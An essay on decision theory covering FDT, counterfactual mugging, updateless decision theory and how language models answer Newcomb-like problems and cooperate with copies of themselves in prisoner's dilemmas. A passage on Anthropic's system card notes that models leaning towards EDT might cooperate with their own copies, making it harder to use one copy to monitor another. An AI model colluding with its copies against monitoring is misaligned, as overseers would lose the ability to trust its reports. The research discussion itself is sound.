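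It is also unclear which other systems are running the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function if its meaning is reversed there. He concludes that no physical fact determines whether a predictor's simulation is running the same algorithm as the agent. This conclusion is too strong for exact physical duplicates, since any interpretation of one fits the other equally well. The problem is more serious for realistic predictors, whose models of an agent would rarely be exact copies.

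MacAskill also asks us to imagine a gene that makes people take one box and also determines whether the money is there. Because the gene isn't a predictor, an FDT agent takes both boxes. Suppose instead that somebody looks at the gene and fills the box accordingly. If this person counts as a predictor, an FDT agent takes one box. There are other cases between these two, in which the intermediary understands what it is doing to varying degrees, and at some point a tiny change should switch the agent's choice. MacAskill finds it implausible that the choice should depend on such a small change.

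The blog essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks the same kind of question about Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two versions of an AI model. If the decision procedure of one had a different output, would the other's output also change? The obvious way to answer is to estimate the probability of each output of the second model given an output of the first. But this relies on correlations, and the essay argues that it would turn FDT into updateless EDT. An agent would again give up smoking because of the lesion, which FDT's defenders wanted to avoid. MacDermott and colleagues are untroubled by the same substitution because they doubt that the lesion problem is well defined.

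So the objection is serious for FDT as a general theory, but it doesn't make every verdict uncertain. If a predictor runs an exact copy of a program on the same input, it is clear enough which outputs must match. Parfit's hitchhiker is harder because the driver reads the hitchhiker's face, though Yudkowsky and Soares present the case as one of FDT's main successes.

### A theory of commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by claiming that FDT agents get more utility than others. They say that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, though they admit that they can't yet define fairness exactly. Schwarz points out that the comparison also depends on which agents we compare. Among people already being blackmailed for $1, those who pay do far better than those who refuse and are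 ruined. FDT agents do better only if we also count how rarely anyone blackmails them. Schwarz accepts that this may be the right way to choose a design for an agent, but he still calls refusing to pay "insane".

He also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse over their whole lives. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So under FDT he has children and is miserable, while a causal agent in the same position has none and is happier. His father's choice gave him life and his own only makes him unhappy, though a defender could say that he owes his existence to this way of reasoning.

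MacAskill thinks the dispute confuses evaluating acts with evaluating characters, rules or ways of making decisions. CDT and EDT are theories of which act is right, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe how well different agents do. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to each kind of thing separately. The right act in town is then to keep the $1,000, but the right sort of person to be is one who would pay. These answers don't contradict each other. Similarly, a person can do more good by never analysing her promises in terms of their consequences.

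A more radical proposal is to read FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of choice. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker would benefit from committing to pay before the driver stops. She could do the same for all such situations at once by resolving now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. FDT would then be an attempt to work out what this general commitment requires. She would pay in town because she had made the commitment, and she wouldn't have to believe that paying affects whether the driver rescued her.

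This makes FDT much less strange. The agent who takes the bomb is keeping a commitment that was very likely to benefit it but turned out terribly. It need not claim that burning to death is the best choice available. Most people would probably break such a commitment when they saw the bomb, but that is a fact about human psychology.

Kavka's argument poses a problem for this proposal. If the hitchhiker knows that she will see no reason to pay once she is in town, it isn't clear that she can commit herself just by resolving to pay. Supporters can reply that people do get up early because they resolved to the night before, even when they would rather stay in bed. Resolutions of this kind may be enough to make someone pay a $1,000 fare, but they are weak evidence that anyone could keep the commitment in front of a bomb.

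The two readings of FDT also lead to different choices in some cases. On the commitment reading, as with son of CDT, an agent has no causal reason to commit to one-boxing against a predictor who has already made the prediction. Supporters answer that hardly anyone has ever had a predictor who studied them closely enough for this to matter. But suppose the driver misjudged a woman who had no intention of paying, and she first hears of FDT when she is standing at the cash machine. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she should pay, because FDT agents need no earlier commitment. If FDT is only a theory of commitment, she can keep her $1,000, because she never committed to paying.

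## Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes an agent who must decide whether to pay for a benefit it never receives, whereas the hitchhiker has already been rescued when she pays her driver.

A predictor tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. The predictor is honest and makes no mistakes, and the agent will never meet it again.

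| | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Gains $10,000 | Loses $100 | +$4,950 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of $4,950, but after tails, paying is a certain loss of $100. An FDT agent still pays. A causal agent refuses because its payment can't bring about the prize. An evidential agent also refuses because it already knows the coin landed tails, so paying would give it no new evidence about the prize.

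Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If it is right with probability p about both kinds of agent, those who would pay gain an average of 5,000p − 50 dollars and those who would refuse gain an average of 5,000(1 − p) dollars, so paying is better when p is above 0.505.

Nesov rules out two reasons the agent might have to pay. An agent that knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, but this agent first hears of the deal after the toss. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in almost all of the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe, so almost no other version of the agent collects the prize.

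### Keeping a secret

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent problem that seems much less strange. In a game played only once, Alice draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob also loses money, under a rule that gives him a reason to state his honest opinion. He is good at working out how Alice thinks, but he is in another room and can't see her face.

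Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she would have lost $1 if she had drawn a high card. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents.

If Alice has drawn the low card, keeping quiet costs her 25 cents and would have helped her only if she had drawn a high one. People often behave this way. An employee who isn't applying for other jobs may still refuse to tell her boss whether she is, because if she answered whenever she wasn't applying, her silence would give her away when she was. But her boss may ask again next year, which gives the employee a causal reason to stay silent that Alice lacks.

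### How an updateless agent chooses

UDT recommends paying the predictor and hiding the card. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. It knows its own source code, receives a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the calculation, which has four steps:

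1. List every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs. Each mapping is a complete policy.
2. Score each one by EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where M(f, E) is the probability of outcome E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility.
3. Pick the mapping with the highest score, f*.
4. Read the actual input X and output f*(X).

UDT uses the input only in the last step. A commuter who follows UDT still takes the back road when she hears "jam", but she uses the report only to look up the action her policy assigns to it. The report never changes the probabilities she used to score the policies. Those probabilities are her *prior*.

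In Nesov's case, the agent has a choice only when it hears "tails, please pay $100". Paying on that input has an expected value of $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing, so f* includes paying. When the agent hears "tails", it looks up the answer in f* and pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says that the decision affects both the heads and tails branches, which have equal weight, and that learning which branch is real does not change those weights.

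In a small problem, a program can choose a whole policy directly. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) found the best policy for Newcomb's problem across a range of predictor accuracies when it had full information about the payoffs.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* traces the idea of choosing policies to Gauthier and others, and argues that UDT also needs the kind of logical dependence that FDT uses. Its example is *retro blackmail*. A researcher copies an AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he copies the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

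A causal agent turns down the rewrite, even if it chooses whole policies. Like son of CDT facing a predictor that has already studied its old code, it thinks it is too late to influence the forecast, so the rewrite could only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. If it is sure that the copy would not rewrite itself, it will pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A UDT agent reasons that the copy runs the same algorithm and will reach the same conclusion, so it accepts the rewrite. The researcher can work this out from the copy and therefore never releases the virus.

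### When it is too late to commit

An evidential agent also pays the $100 if it commits itself in time. To see how much time it has, suppose the predictor makes its forecast on Monday, tosses the coin on Tuesday and announces the result on Wednesday. Someone offers to bind the agent to pay if the coin lands tails, and the predictor took this offer into account in its forecast.

| When the offer comes | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
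|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Pays up to $4,950 | Pays up to $4,950 |
| Tuesday night | Declines | Pays up to $4,950 |
| Wednesday, after "tails" | Declines | Declines |

By Tuesday night, the causal agent can no longer influence the forecast, and being bound would cost it $50 on average. The evidential agent still wants to be bound, because accepting would be evidence that the predictor forecast that it would pay. It stops wanting to be bound only when it hears the result. A UDT agent doesn't need the offer on any of these days.

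Nesov's agent learns the rules and the result together, so it has no chance to commit between the two. An evidential agent could prepare by resolving early in life to keep every bargain that it would have accepted beforehand. If it can keep this resolution, it will behave much like a UDT agent from then on, but it will judge later bargains by its beliefs on the day it made the resolution, including anything it had already learned. If it first considers the matter after learning the result, it keeps its $100.

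### Is it worth paying for a prize that doesn't exist?

The main argument for paying is the expected gain of $4,950 from being the sort of person who pays. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrates this by imagining that the predictor instead tells you the coin landed heads, and that you would now have $10,000 if you were the sort of person who pays after tails. You would certainly wish you were. The reader adds that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens had better do X when Y happens.

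Another reader replies that the two announcements are no longer equally likely, because the predictor has already made one of them. This is the central disagreement. Everyone accepts that the policy of paying was better before the toss, but a person who refuses thinks this is no longer a reason to pay, because the gamble is over.

The second argument is that an updateless agent is stable. Unlike a causal or evidential agent, it already acts as it would have committed itself to act, so it has no reason to rewrite its code. This is an advantage for anyone who wants to build an agent that stays as built. It is a weaker argument about what the agent should do on Wednesday, because a design can be good overall and still require the agent to act badly in a particular case.

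Supporters of paying can also point to a symmetrical version, in which the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that never pays, because it ignores what it would have done after the other result, gains nothing.

This doesn't yet show that anyone should be updateless, because an evidential agent would pay too. Its paying after tails is excellent evidence that it would have paid after heads. We can weaken that evidence by raising the request after tails to $200, since someone who refuses $200 might still have paid $100. An agent that would pay both sums still gains at least $9,800 whatever happens. The argument for an updateless policy therefore looks very strong in this version, where each possible self pays for the other's prize and both come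 out ahead. In Nesov's original, the self that sees tails only pays, so one could sensibly join the mutual arrangement and still refuse the one-sided one.

The argument against paying is that the agent knows the coin landed tails, so paying cannot win it the $10,000. According to LessWrong's summary of the case, Nesov himself worried that the slogan "rationalists should win" seems to support refusing, because the person who pays is $100 poorer and nobody is richer. An agent that cares only about what actually happens can keep the money without contradicting itself.

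Our intuitions are again a poor guide, because small changes to the story add other reasons to pay. One of Nesov's readers imagines a raffle with a $10,000 prize and only two tickets left, at $100 each. You are out when the seller calls, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back, as the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend who, unlike the predictor, spent his own money and deserves gratitude, and you may want his help again. Also unlike the predictor, he would have given you the prize even if you were the sort of person who wouldn't repay him for a losing ticket.

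Repetition has a similar effect. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if the predictor regularly makes such offers. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* points out that CDT seems to recommend paying in that case too, because paying today improves the agent's chances next time.

### The predictor who rewards refusal

A reader of Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first predictor. If p is the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p is the probability of meeting Nesov's predictor, the paying policy is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so a UDT agent refuses.

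An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Nesov's predictor is the one asking for money, as one reader did, because that would mean updating on which predictor turned up. A better reply is that for every No-mega there might be a third predictor that rewards payment, so the extra predictors roughly cancel out. That may be right, but it is a claim about which predictors are likely to exist, so UDT recommends paying only if the agent started with a suitable prior.

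It is not obvious where a suitable prior would come from. Demski and Garrabrant object that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. A real agent is smaller than the world it lives in and has to think of new possibilities over time. Its earliest self may never have thought of predictors, let alone assigned them probabilities, in which case it couldn't have had a policy for dealing with them.

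### Tossing a digit of pi

A harder version replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. The predictor announces that the millionth decimal digit of pi is odd and asks the agent for $100. It says that if the digit had been even, it would have paid the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have handed over the $100 on learning that the digit was odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may think odd and even equally likely, which again makes paying worth $4,950. But this agent has a computer and can check the digit, after which it knows that the prize was logically impossible.

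*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* considers someone who has to write the agent's program before anybody can calculate the digit. If she thinks odd and even are equally likely, she will probably want the program to pay even if it later sees a proof that it has lost. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the resulting conflict, in which an agent with little computing power would design a powerful successor that pays, but a powerful agent that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 would refuse. The note tentatively suggests that the powerful agent should inherit a "logical prior" from its less capable creators and decline to calculate certain facts. It would then pay the mugger, but if offered an ordinary bet on the same digit, it would calculate the digit and bet accordingly.

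UDT does not specify how much the agent's prior should include about the digit. If the prior gives probability q to the digit being even, paying is the better policy when 10,000q exceeds 100(1 − q), which is true for any q above 1 in 101, so a very small doubt is enough. Somebody who has never heard of pi might think its first decimal digit equally likely to be odd or even, and an agent with that person's prior would pay a mugger who pointed out that the digit is 1. An agent whose prior already included every digit would never pay. Using whatever the agent's creators knew on the day they finished the program seems a natural compromise, but then the agent's choice depends on whether a programmer happened to look up the digit that morning.

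A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the problem is not well defined if the agent checks the digit. When the digit favours the agent, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was unfavourable, but a correct check could never give that result. The predictor could suppose that the check malfunctions, or that the agent trusts the predictor's report of the digit, but the agent might respond differently in each case.

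Schwarz suggests a way for FDT to avoid impossible suppositions about the agent's own choice. The agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses differently, which is an ordinary possibility, instead of supposing that a fixed mathematical function has a different output. This doesn't help with suppositions about the digit, because an odd digit would still be odd whatever kind of agent was choosing.

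### Could the agent be the simulation?

A causal theorist may be able to pay the $100 without becoming updateless. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the real agent after tails or a simulated agent after heads. Paying loses $100 in the first case and *causes* the real agent to get $10,000 in the second. By the causal formula, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as its value before the toss.

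The agent still cares only about what actually happens, but it no longer knows that the coin landed tails, because it might be a simulation. This uncertainty requires the agent to believe that an otherwise honest predictor lies to simulations about the coin. As in Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent must also care about money that only the real agent will receive.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this approach extends using *Generalised Thirding*, a rule under which an agent gives each position it might be in a probability proportional to the expected number of copies of itself there. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 75% of the time. We can model it as tossing a coin, filling the second box at random after heads and simulating the agent after tails. There is always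 one real agent, and half the time there is also a simulated one, so the agent should think it has a 1/3 chance of being simulated. The expected gain from one-boxing is then 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000, or about $332,667. A causal agent with these beliefs therefore takes one box, which was also the best policy ex ante.

Few real predictors work this way, so Cooper and colleagues also consider predictions that depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. They prove that if the prediction changes smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing an act, some beliefs about the agent's own location make the best ex ante policy ratifiable. A causal agent that holds such beliefs and expects to follow the policy can then do so. The result also covers a predictor that based its forecast on the agent's genes, before the agent could influence anything.

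The proof is less helpful to a causal theorist when nobody runs a simulation. The agent must then treat the prediction as if it were a copy of itself, with a weight that depends on how strongly the prediction responds to its policy. Cooper and colleagues justify this by suggesting that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that is certain to act as it does. But someone who knows that the predictor used a questionnaire has no ordinary evidence that she might be inside the predictor's mind, so these beliefs seem designed to produce the desired choice.

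A ratifiable policy can also be a bad one. In one of their examples, an agent chooses how often to cooperate with a twin whose behaviour loosely follows her own. The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which gives her an average payoff of about 2.19. Never cooperating is also ratifiable and gives her 2.08. Cooperating about 36% of the time is ratifiable too, even though it gives her about 1.68, the lowest average payoff of any policy. CDT permits all three. Nesov's case doesn't have this problem if the predictor runs a single simulation, because paying is then better by $4,950 whatever probability the agent assigns to paying.

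The method can fail if the prediction changes in jumps. Nozick's original predictor changes this way because it leaves the second box empty if it expects the person to choose at random. Someone certain to take one box finds a million dollars in it, but someone who randomises with even a small chance of taking both boxes finds it empty. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one problem with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about location make the best policy ratifiable. Beliefs are "reasonable" in their sense if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, treats its choice as making that copy more likely to choose the same way, and gives no probability to positions that never occur. Their results also require the copies to randomise independently.

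With the digit of pi, whether the agent should pay depends on whether it trusts its own arithmetic. If the predictor merely tells it that the digit is odd, the agent might be a simulation that has been told a lie, and it can pay for the same reason as before. If the agent has calculated the digit itself, it could be a simulation only if the predictor had tampered with the calculation. It should still pay if it gives this possibility a probability above 1 in 101, and refuse if it is sure of its calculation.

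## The twin prisoner's dilemma and language models

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two copies of the same program must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each program's only goal is to maximize its own points, and they play only once. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

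| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

In effect, each copy chooses whether to give up 1 point so that the other gets 2. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. The causal formula gives cooperating a value of 2q − 1 and defecting a value of 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so under CDT both copies defect and get 0 points.

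Under EDT, a copy treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. Let p be the probability that the twin makes the same choice, and suppose that p is the same whether the copy cooperates or defects:

Cooperate: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Defect: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p

Cooperating is better when p is above 0.75. If p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. An FDT agent also cooperates with an exact copy, because the same decision procedure produces both choices.

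With these payoffs, the dilemma is Newcomb's problem with a twin in place of the predictor. The twin's cooperation is worth 2 points, like the money in the second box, and defecting always adds 1 point, like the money in the first. The cut-off from Newcomb's problem, 1/2 + T/(2M), gives 0.75 here too, since T is 1 and M is 2. The formula does not apply if the gain from defecting depends on what the twin does. If defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2, for example, EDT would favour cooperating only when p was above 11/12, or about 0.92.

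Gibbard and Harper replied to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument by saying that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational. That reply is harder to use in the twin dilemma, where nobody awards prizes and the cooperators' points come from each other. A causal theorist can still say that each cooperator was lucky to have a generous partner and would have got 2 points by defecting.

### Two samples from one model

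People rarely interact with anyone who reasons exactly as they do, but a language model might. A model's responses to a prompt depend on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and a company can run many copies with the same weights at once. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that interacting AI agents already often run on the same family of models, partly because users choose from the few most capable ones.

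Two copies given the same prompt may still choose differently. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. So the copies have the same probability of cooperating, but one may cooperate while the other defects.

Suppose a model knows that it cooperates in 90% of such cases. Two copies then make the same choice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, which is above the 75% cut-off, but an evidential model should still defect. Its twin will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the model does, so cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1.8. As with the predictor who always predicts "both", a high overall rate of agreement isn't enough. With these payoffs, an evidential model should cooperate only if the probability that its twin cooperates is more than 0.5 higher given that the model cooperates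 than given that it defects.

If the model is unsure how often it cooperates, its choice is evidence about its own cooperation rate and therefore about its twin. The table shows four beliefs a model might start with, each with an average rate of 50%.

| Belief about its own rate | Twin cooperates, if it cooperates | Twin cooperates, if it defects | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either 0% or 100% | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
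| Extreme rates likelier (the "Jeffreys prior") | 3/4 | 1/4 | Indifferent |
| All rates equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | Defect |
| Exactly 50% | 1/2 | 1/2 | Defect |

An evidential model may therefore stop cooperating once it learns enough about itself, for instance by running the same prompt a thousand times and counting how often it cooperates. This resembles the tickle defence, in which self-knowledge removes the evidence that an act would otherwise provide.

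An agent that chooses a policy for all its copies doesn't have this problem. If every copy cooperates with probability c, the average payoff is c² × 1 + c(1 − c) × (2 − 1) = c. The best policy is therefore to cooperate every time, however much the agent knows about itself.

How a real model plays against its copy thus depends on its decision theory, its beliefs about itself, and whether it applies either when choosing. Researchers have mostly studied models' decision theories by asking the models questions.

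### What DTBench measures

A team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created the main test, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). According to the research institute Epoch AI, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, and Caspar Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of them. Of the 537 questions, 407 test capability, for example by asking what CDT would recommend in some situation. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing, and don't count towards the model's score because they have no objectively correct answers.

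In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing. A second expert, Emery Cooper, checked every answer, and the team thinks a perfect or very nearly perfect score is possible. This half of the benchmark therefore has little room left to distinguish the best models.

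So the strongest models can identify what the theories recommend, but it is less clear that they have settled views of their own. A companion benchmark, ACCoRD, tests whether a model's beliefs and preferences on conceptual questions are consistent. For example, it prompts one instance of a model for the probability of A and another for the probability of A and B together, which can't be higher than the probability of A alone. Cooper and colleagues found that even the highest-scoring models fall well short of full consistency.

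Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains why the company tests decision theory. Models that lean towards EDT may be better at cooperating with each other, even without direct interaction. That could make it harder to use such a model to monitor its own copies, but also easier for other agents to cooperate with it. These predictions are about how models behave, whereas DTBench records their answers to multiple-choice questions.

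### More capable models reject CDT more often

Anthropic cites the DTBench team's earlier finding that models with higher capability scores tend to give answers more favourable to EDT. The team reports that Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests for the system cards of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5. In 2026 the team noticed that the correlation was almost perfect among Anthropic's models and much weaker among OpenAI's. The table gives the correlation r between rejecting CDT and three other measures, where 1 means the models lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

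| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability score | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Score on TextArena, a separate ranking | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

Across all developers, the correlation with capability is 0.80, and it is still 0.78 without Anthropic's models.

The team doesn't know the cause. Specialists in decision theory favour two-boxing by a wide margin, so among humans expertise seems to go with accepting CDT, which counts against the idea that anyone who understands decision theory well enough will give it up. Release date also predicts the attitudes of Anthropic's flagship models just as well as capability does, so the cause could be anything else that changed steadily from one Claude model to the next.

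One suggestion is that Anthropic trains its models on more text from LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular, or on text influenced by LessWrong. Other developers may then have trained their models on Claude's answers. Another suggestion is that every model leans towards EDT to the same degree, but the more capable ones are better at working out which answer fits. The DTBench team tested this by comparing capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. A model's general capability still helped predict its attitude after they controlled for how well it understood the scenario, which counts against this explanation.

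A model might also give the answer it predicts people expect. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes by default but took one when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers think and consider its own position. Yet when other researchers asked Fable 100 times for its favourite decision theory, it always named FDT, which recommends taking one box. The prompts differed, so these results may not show a contradiction within a single conversation, but they are a reason to doubt that one can infer a model's choice from its stated decision theory.

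### EDT or FDT?

The attitude score can show that a model rejects CDT, but it gives little information about what the model accepts instead. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a review of the Opus 4.7 system card, argues that the rising line reflects something other than EDT. Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. The review suggests that capable models are moving towards a different pattern of choices, with FDT the obvious candidate, and that a test designed to separate EDT from CDT can't measure this properly.

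The DTBench team largely agreed in the comments that its test can't distinguish EDT from FDT. The two theories give the same answer to nearly all the attitude questions, with a few exceptions such as Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. The team did correct the review's assumption that an EDT answer in the smoking lesion means giving up smoking. Defenders of EDT usually deny this, so the dataset contains very few such problems and doesn't assume that EDT recommends abstaining in them.

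Cooper then went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. After setting aside some that partly tested something else, she counted 17:

- On 13, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer.
- On 2, FDT and updateless EDT differ from ordinary EDT.
- On 1, EDT and FDT differ because the question mentions EDT by name.
- The last is unclear.

Most of Opus 4.7's disagreements with EDT came where EDT and FDT agree, so FDT explains few of them. One of the 13 has the structure of a smoking lesion problem. EDT (with the tickle defence) and FDT both recommend the equivalent of smoking there, but Opus chose the equivalent of abstaining.

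The questions that Cooper set aside show another difficulty. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the benchmark records as the CDT answer. But someone who rejects CDT could easily think the assistant has no duty to mention it. The 16 partly non-EDT responses to questions of this kind probably made Opus 4.7 look less favourable to EDT than it is.

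### An informal test of seven models

In early 2026 a LessWrong user asked seven models for their "personal" answer to Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. The models were ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max.

The user then reduced the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini stayed with one box, though Gemini became much less confident. Qwen, which had not saved the earlier conversation, now declined to give a personal answer.

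DeepSeek and Grok both calculated the expected values for a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and both found that two-boxing is worth about $20 more. DeepSeek therefore took both boxes, with 95% confidence, but Grok still took one. The user suggested that models that switch had probably not been reasoning from principle, and that Grok's choice was more principled, though less rational in a narrow sense.

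It seems more accurate to call DeepSeek the consistent one. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend two boxes here, so no theory discussed so far supports what Grok did. Claude also kept to one box, arguing that the structure of the problem hadn't changed and that one-boxing still earned more, $1,001 instead of $1,000. That is correct if the predictor never errs, but not if it is right only 99% of the time. These models may have learned that one-boxing is the clever answer without fully learning why.

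The user also asked about the smoking lesion. Qwen refused again, and the other six chose to smoke, all with high confidence except Kimi. One-boxing and smoking together look like FDT, which some of the models named and the user thought was the closest fit. But an evidential agent who accepts the tickle defence makes the same two choices, so these answers can't distinguish the theories either.

The user called the test an exploration and listed several of its limits. The models' confidence changed when the questions were repeated in slightly different words, and the word "personal" may have influenced their answers. Claude and ChatGPT were also running in accounts that might have stored the user's preferences. The smoking question came in the same conversation as the others, so a model may have kept its answer consistent with its earlier ones. Above all, each model only described what it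 would do, with no predictor and nothing to win.

### Cooperating with a similar model

Kundu and colleagues come closer to testing how models act, because their models had to make a choice in a game instead of saying which theory they preferred. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then had it play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They collected ten choices from each model at every level of similarity. In this first experiment, the similarity scores were made up.

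When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Here is how they responded to the scores:

| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
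| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, with a slow rise |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. Their written reasoning suggests self-interest more than kindness. A second model searched it for 17 kinds of justification and found that maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, while concern for both players' total welfare was mostly absent. As similarity rose, the reasoning increasingly included the argument that two players who think alike will choose alike, so each does best by cooperating. Douglas Hofstadter called this *superrationality*, and it appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control, as CDT recommends, and defected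 even at 100% similarity.

Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a formal model. A similarity of b means that if one player switches strategy, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise doesn't switch. Suppose two players with the payoffs at the start of this section both plan to defect. A player who switches to cooperation would get an expected payoff of b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1) = 2b − 1, which is better than the 0 from mutual defection when b is above 0.5. If both plan to cooperate, a player who switches to defection would expect 2(1 − b), which is worse than the 1 from mutual cooperation when b is above 0.5. Above that level, mutual cooperation is therefore the only stable outcome.

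This cut-off is lower than 0.75 because b is not the chance of a match. A twin that copied the agent half the time and otherwise tossed a coin would have a b of 0.5 but would match the agent's choice 75% of the time. The models could not determine which quantity a score of "70%" stood for, and many treated it as the chance of a match.

#### Does the score mean anything?

If these models were reasoning about evidence, they would ignore a score unrelated to how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested this with five of the models by varying the stated source of the score. The sources included tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, a set of Newcomb-like problems, and sequences of random die rolls or coin tosses. The source made little difference to how much the models cooperated, even though the prompt encouraged them to consider its relevance.

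Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the similarity score came from random numbers. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified such a score as noise, yet when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. In the first experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the score measured how *different* the players were, although it carried the same information.

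These results make it hard to attribute the cooperation to EDT. An evidential agent cooperates because its choice is good evidence about the other player's, and a matching sequence of coin tosses provides no such evidence. The models give the right kind of argument, but in some cases a persuasive label seems to be enough to trigger it. People can behave similarly. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday.

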